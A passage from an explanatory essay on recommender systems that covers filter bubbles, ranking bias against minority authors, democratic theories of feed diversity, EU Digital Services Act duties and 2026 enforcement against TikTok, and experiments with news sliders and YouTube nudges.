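*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three obstacles for outsiders studying a recommender system: they can't change it, observe what it shows people, or learn how it works. It proposes experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and offer them to real users. Researchers could test a new ranking without the company's permission. They would learn how people on Bluesky respond to that ranking, but would still need data from Facebook or X to find out what those companies'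 algorithms do.

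## When the patterns count as harms, in ethics and in law

A fall in the number of topics in a feed or in women's share of the top accounts can be measured, but calling either one a harm also implies that somebody is worse off or treated unfairly compared with an alternative the platform could have offered. Michiels and colleagues left that claim out of their definition of the filter bubble, so anyone who calls a filter bubble harmful has to say what the narrowing damages.

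### What a narrow feed is supposed to damage

Critics usually argue that these patterns weaken autonomy, shared facts or public deliberation. Autonomy is a person's ability to live by reasons she would endorse. A recommender can reduce it by hiding things she would have chosen, or by steering her without her knowledge. The feed's variety matters less. A narrow feed respects her autonomy if she asked for it, but even a varied feed may not if it is designed to keep her scrolling past midnight.

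The worry about shared facts concerns whole populations. Two people can argue about unemployment more usefully if they roughly agree on how many people are out of work, so the difference between their feeds matters more here than the diversity within each feed.

In deliberation, people give one another reasons and sometimes change their minds. This requires contact with opposing arguments and some willingness to listen. A feed full of opponents' insults provides that contact but probably makes people less willing to listen.

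### Theories of democracy that want different kinds of diversity

Philosophers disagree about what democracy needs, and therefore about how much shared facts and deliberation matter. In *Breaking the filter bubble*, Bozdag and van den Hoven (2015) compare several theories of democracy and the kinds of information each one calls for. The example in the last column, a feed during a local dispute over a rent cap, is invented.

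| Theory | What diversity is for | What the feed should include |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Knowing the options and choosing freely | The main positions, which the reader may ignore |
| Deliberative | Reasoning together towards better decisions | The best arguments and evidence on each side |
| Contestatory | Noticing and challenging what the powerful do | The council's plans, and other people who object to them |
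| Agonistic | Keeping conflict open and including those whom others shut out | Tenants who reject the terms of the debate, including angry ones |

Agonists think that political conflict is permanent and that a supposed consensus often just silences the losers. Although ranking hostile posts lower has slightly warmed people's feelings towards the other party, agonists might therefore object that it also demotes posts by people who may have good reason to sound hostile, such as a tenant facing eviction.

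Bozdag and van den Hoven examined software designed to break filter bubbles and found that it mostly followed the norms of two theories of democracy, the liberal and the deliberative. One such tool, Balancer, showed readers a stick figure weighed down on one side by their liberal or conservative reading. It could make readers aware of their habits, but did nothing to help groups that neither party represented. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* later similarly criticized research on news recommenders for often ignoring agonism.

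Helberger and colleagues, in *Exposure diversity as a design principle* (2018), ask how a recommender could be built to widen what people see. An engineer who tries this has to choose among the theories, because the software needs a formula. If the formula rewards equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing articles, an article from a tenants' union that belongs to neither side adds nothing to the score. The theories still agree on some cases. A feed that hid every mention of the rent cap from the people the cap affected would fail under all four.

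### What a low rank costs

The main complaint about the glass ceiling concerns equality of opportunity, which has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form requires only that the same rules apply to everyone. The stronger form, which John Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their background.

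The mentoring model by Avin and colleagues meets the first standard but not the second. Its rules treat both groups alike and everyone is equally talented, but minority members still have worse chances of reaching the top. The first standard alone seems too lenient, since it allows two equally good researchers to end up with very different careers because their groups differ in size.

Losing visibility also differs from losing a job or income. Suppose two illustrators each drop from 20,000 viewers a month to 15,000. One sells a print to one in every thousand viewers, so she loses five sales a month. The other draws for pleasure, so the smaller audience may disappoint her but doesn't reduce her income.

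How much a lower rank harms someone also depends on cut-offs. If a recruiter contacts the first ten people in a search, a candidate who falls from 10th place to 11th loses the opportunity, while one who falls from 40th to 60th loses nothing. A small bias can therefore do serious damage at one point in a ranking and none at another. Since attention is limited, somebody has to come last, and a low rank wrongs a person only if the reason for it is unfair.

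### A jazz fan, a support group and an accurate ranking

Consider a jazz fan whose weekly suggestions shrink from eight genres to one over a year. He is in a filter bubble, by Michiels and colleagues' definition, if the recommender caused the change. The change hasn't deprived him of facts he needs as a citizen or harmed public debate, so the remaining possible harm is to his autonomy. If he can search for samba whenever he likes and wouldn't mind the change if he learned of it, he hasn't been harmed. But if he loved samba and stopped hearing it because he skipped two songs while cooking, the software has kept from him something he would have chosen. The playlist could be identical in both cases, so a diversity score can't distinguish them.

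Isolation and low visibility can protect a persecuted minority. For example, gay people in a country that imprisons them for being gay might run a closed online support group. The group may look like an echo chamber, but its members have good reason to distrust outsiders. More content from the other side would mean more messages from people who want them jailed, and a people recommender that suggested members to their neighbours could put them in danger.

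Such a group can also serve democracy. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1990 that excluded groups need their own spaces to work out their interests before they address a wider public. The group could still harm its members, for instance if they dismissed sound advice about HIV treatment because the doctors were outsiders.

The hardest case is a ranking that accurately reflects followers' preferences. Suppose women are half of a platform's authors, but followers choosing on their own would give them only 20 of the top 100 places, and the ranking also gives them 20. The ranking doesn't add to the disparity. Its users are content, and any other order would fit their preferences less well.

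Customer preference is a weak defence for discrimination in employment. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a US appeals court rejected an airline's argument that it hired only women as cabin attendants because passengers preferred them. But a reader who follows only men hasn't refused anyone a job, and few people would want her to have to justify her choices. A platform falls between the reader and the airline, since it doesn't employ the authors but decides which of them millions of people see.

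The strength of the women's complaint depends largely on what followers prefer. The complaint is fairly weak if followers like football more than gardening and more men write about football. It is much stronger if followers respond less warmly to the same post under a woman's name, and stronger still if a high ranking brings in money. An experiment could distinguish these cases by showing identical posts under different names. The platform can't dismiss a strong complaint just because its predictions are accurate, especially since users accept only slightly fewer suggestions after some corrections.

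### Which links to harm researchers have measured

| Link from pattern to harm | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| Ranking hides things people would choose | A short-video platform's bedtime campaign revealed a taste for celebrity clips that its feed had not been serving |
| Feeds leave people knowing less | A chronological feed did not change political knowledge, and removing reshared posts reduced knowledge of the news |
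| One-sided feeds make people more hostile to opponents | Fewer like-minded posts changed nothing measurable, but fewer hostile posts warmed feelings by about two degrees |
| Lower visibility costs people work or income | Studies of people recommenders counted ties, suggestions and ranks, not jobs or pay |

The feeling thermometer measures deliberation only roughly, because a person can feel warmer towards the other party without listening more carefully to its arguments. The last link is the least tested, although it is probably the one most people have in mind when they call the glass ceiling unjust. A professional network could test it by randomly varying suggestions and recording who later gets interviews.

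### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates recommender systems without requiring anyone's feed to be diverse.

Article 27 applies to online platforms in general. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why. If it offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the site where the ranked items appear.

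The other three articles apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would normally qualify, and so would a list of the most popular accounts, though such a list could leave a minority less visible than before.

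Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including risks from the design of their recommenders. The risks include negative effects on non-discrimination, media pluralism, civic discourse, elections and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing the recommender.

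Vicinanza, in *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act*, discusses these duties in terms of user autonomy. That fits Articles 27 and 38 well, since they give people information and a way to opt out. Articles 34 and 35 go further, because they apply even if every user is happy with the ranking. A ranking that hides women could in principle count as a risk to non-discrimination. But the company would only have to assess that risk and respond adequately, which is a much weaker duty than having to give women half of the top places.

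### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission enforces these duties against very large platforms. Its 2026 findings on the feeds of TikTok and Meta concerned compulsive use, minors and mental health, not political bubbles or glass ceilings. In February the Commission objected to TikTok's "addictive design", including infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalized recommender. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports a similar finding against Meta in July. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalized recommendations among the features at issue. Its headline describes the violation as settled, but the finding was preliminary.

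On 6 November the European Commission turned to the recommender itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* argues that the feed's feedback loop can harm users' mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. "Rabbit hole" here means repetition. The videos need not become more extreme, and each one may comply with TikTok's rules. The Commission is therefore treating a form of narrowing as harmful in itself, but only for certain subjects, so a jazz fan's feed could narrow just as quickly without a breach.

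Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. The earlier findings had mentioned recommenders, but now one is the main target.

TikTok had recognized the risk in its own 2025 assessment, where it called it "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out several gaps in the assessment. TikTok's main safeguard is software that spaces out similar videos, but the company doesn't say how much repetition it allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". TikTok also gives one rating to a category of risks that includes dangerous challenges and overuse, and lowers that rating from medium-high to medium after counting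 its safeguards.

Part of TikTok's evidence for the lower rating is the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola notes, the spacing software applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals can't show whether a lonely user still gets one sad video after another. TikTok could produce better evidence by giving a random group of users stronger spacing and comparing how often they and other users get long runs of sad videos.

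None of these findings is final, and TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a 3 December release about scam advertisements, describes the remaining steps. The Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a formal decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

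### The US Filter Bubble Transparency Act

The United States came closest to a similar rule with the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which Republican senator John Thune introduced in 2019 and again in 2021. It would have made large platforms tell users when a ranking relied on personal data they had not expressly provided for that purpose, and offer a version that did not use such data. Neither bill became law. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a larger package on children's online safety that included a version of the act, but the House never passed the package.

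Congress has since concentrated on protecting minors. DWT's *Federal online safety legislation hits Congress* (2026) lists an Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act among 19 online safety bills. On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, which combines several proposals on children's safety and privacy (Congressional Research Service, *The House Passes the KIDS Act*, 2026). The vote was 267 to 117, but the bill is unlikely to pass the Senate, according to Bernard's *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (2026). A Senate committee advanced its own bills the following month (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

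Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act would have done less about filter bubbles than its name suggests. A user who follows forty accounts from one political side would have seen the same one-sided posts in the alternative feed the bill required. The bill would have protected her autonomy by letting her refuse a certain kind of ranking, but it would have left the diversity of her reading up to her.

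### Giving readers the controls

The effect of rules that offer people a choice depends on how people use it. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence from a news recommender they built with adjustable settings. Their study circulated in 2026, but it is a 2024 conference paper with data from late 2021.

In the experiment, 102 American voters each rated 30 political articles, which took about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also see how left-wing or right-wing their recommendations were on each of 11 topics, such as guns or taxes, and move sliders to change this.

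Liu and colleagues scored articles from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative) and defined extremeness as the average distance from zero of the 200 articles the system ranked highest for each person. Extremeness fell by 0.20 for people with sliders and by 0.08 for people without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people with sliders, it fell by about 0.4 for those whose recommendations had started out moderately or very extreme and tended to rise for those whose recommendations had started out mildest.

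Political diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.16 in both groups. A feed can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. For example, a feed with equal numbers of articles at all five scores has an extremeness of 1.2 and a diversity of 1. If every article then scores −1, extremeness falls to 1 and diversity to 0.

The study offers only indirect evidence that the new interface made people more aware of their filter bubbles. At the end, both groups thought they had seen diverse articles, but people without sliders became much less sure after seeing a chart of what they had read. A simple chart may raise awareness more than sliders do, although people with sliders felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work. The study did not test whether political attitudes changed.

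### Adding balanced news to YouTube

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) compared changing the data behind the recommendations with trying to persuade the user. The main analysis covers 1,188 frequent American YouTube users who installed a browser extension for four weeks between November 2022 and January 2023.

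The first week provided a baseline. For the next two weeks, the extension secretly added news videos to one group's viewing histories by playing one in the background every ten minutes while the browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. A second group saw banners about the benefits of news, and a third saw no change.

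| News as a share of | First week | Next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, background videos | 7.9% | 16.4% |
| Videos watched, background videos | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Videos watched, banners | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Videos watched, no change | 4.2% | 3.6% |

People in the background-video group watched about one more news video per day of use than the group with no change. In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, news still made up 19% of their recommendations and 8.7% of what they watched. Their recommendations also moved towards the political centre. On a scale where 0 is the centre, the average for very conservative users fell from 0.35 to 0.24. Conservatives' viewing also became less one-sided, but it stayed further to the right than their recommendations.

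The banners had almost no effect. Only 12.7% of the people who saw them clicked the button for more news, and the banners did not make participants agree more strongly that watching news was important. Most participants already agreed, so a lack of awareness probably hadn't kept them from the news.

Yu and colleagues found no effect of the extra news on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, affective polarization or support for democratic norms. This finding is weaker evidence than the result on viewing because it comes from comparing people by how much news they watched, which was partly their own choice. Two weeks may also be too short for attitudes to change.

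The researchers defend promoting news by comparing it to offering oatmeal to someone who would rather have ice cream for breakfast. Participants did not spend less time on YouTube, so the extra news doesn't seem to have driven them away. But they had agreed to join a study and could uninstall the extension. A platform that did the same to everyone without telling them would be personalizing in secret, even if it meant to counter the effects of hidden personalization. People who object to filter bubbles on grounds of autonomy would have reason to object to that too.
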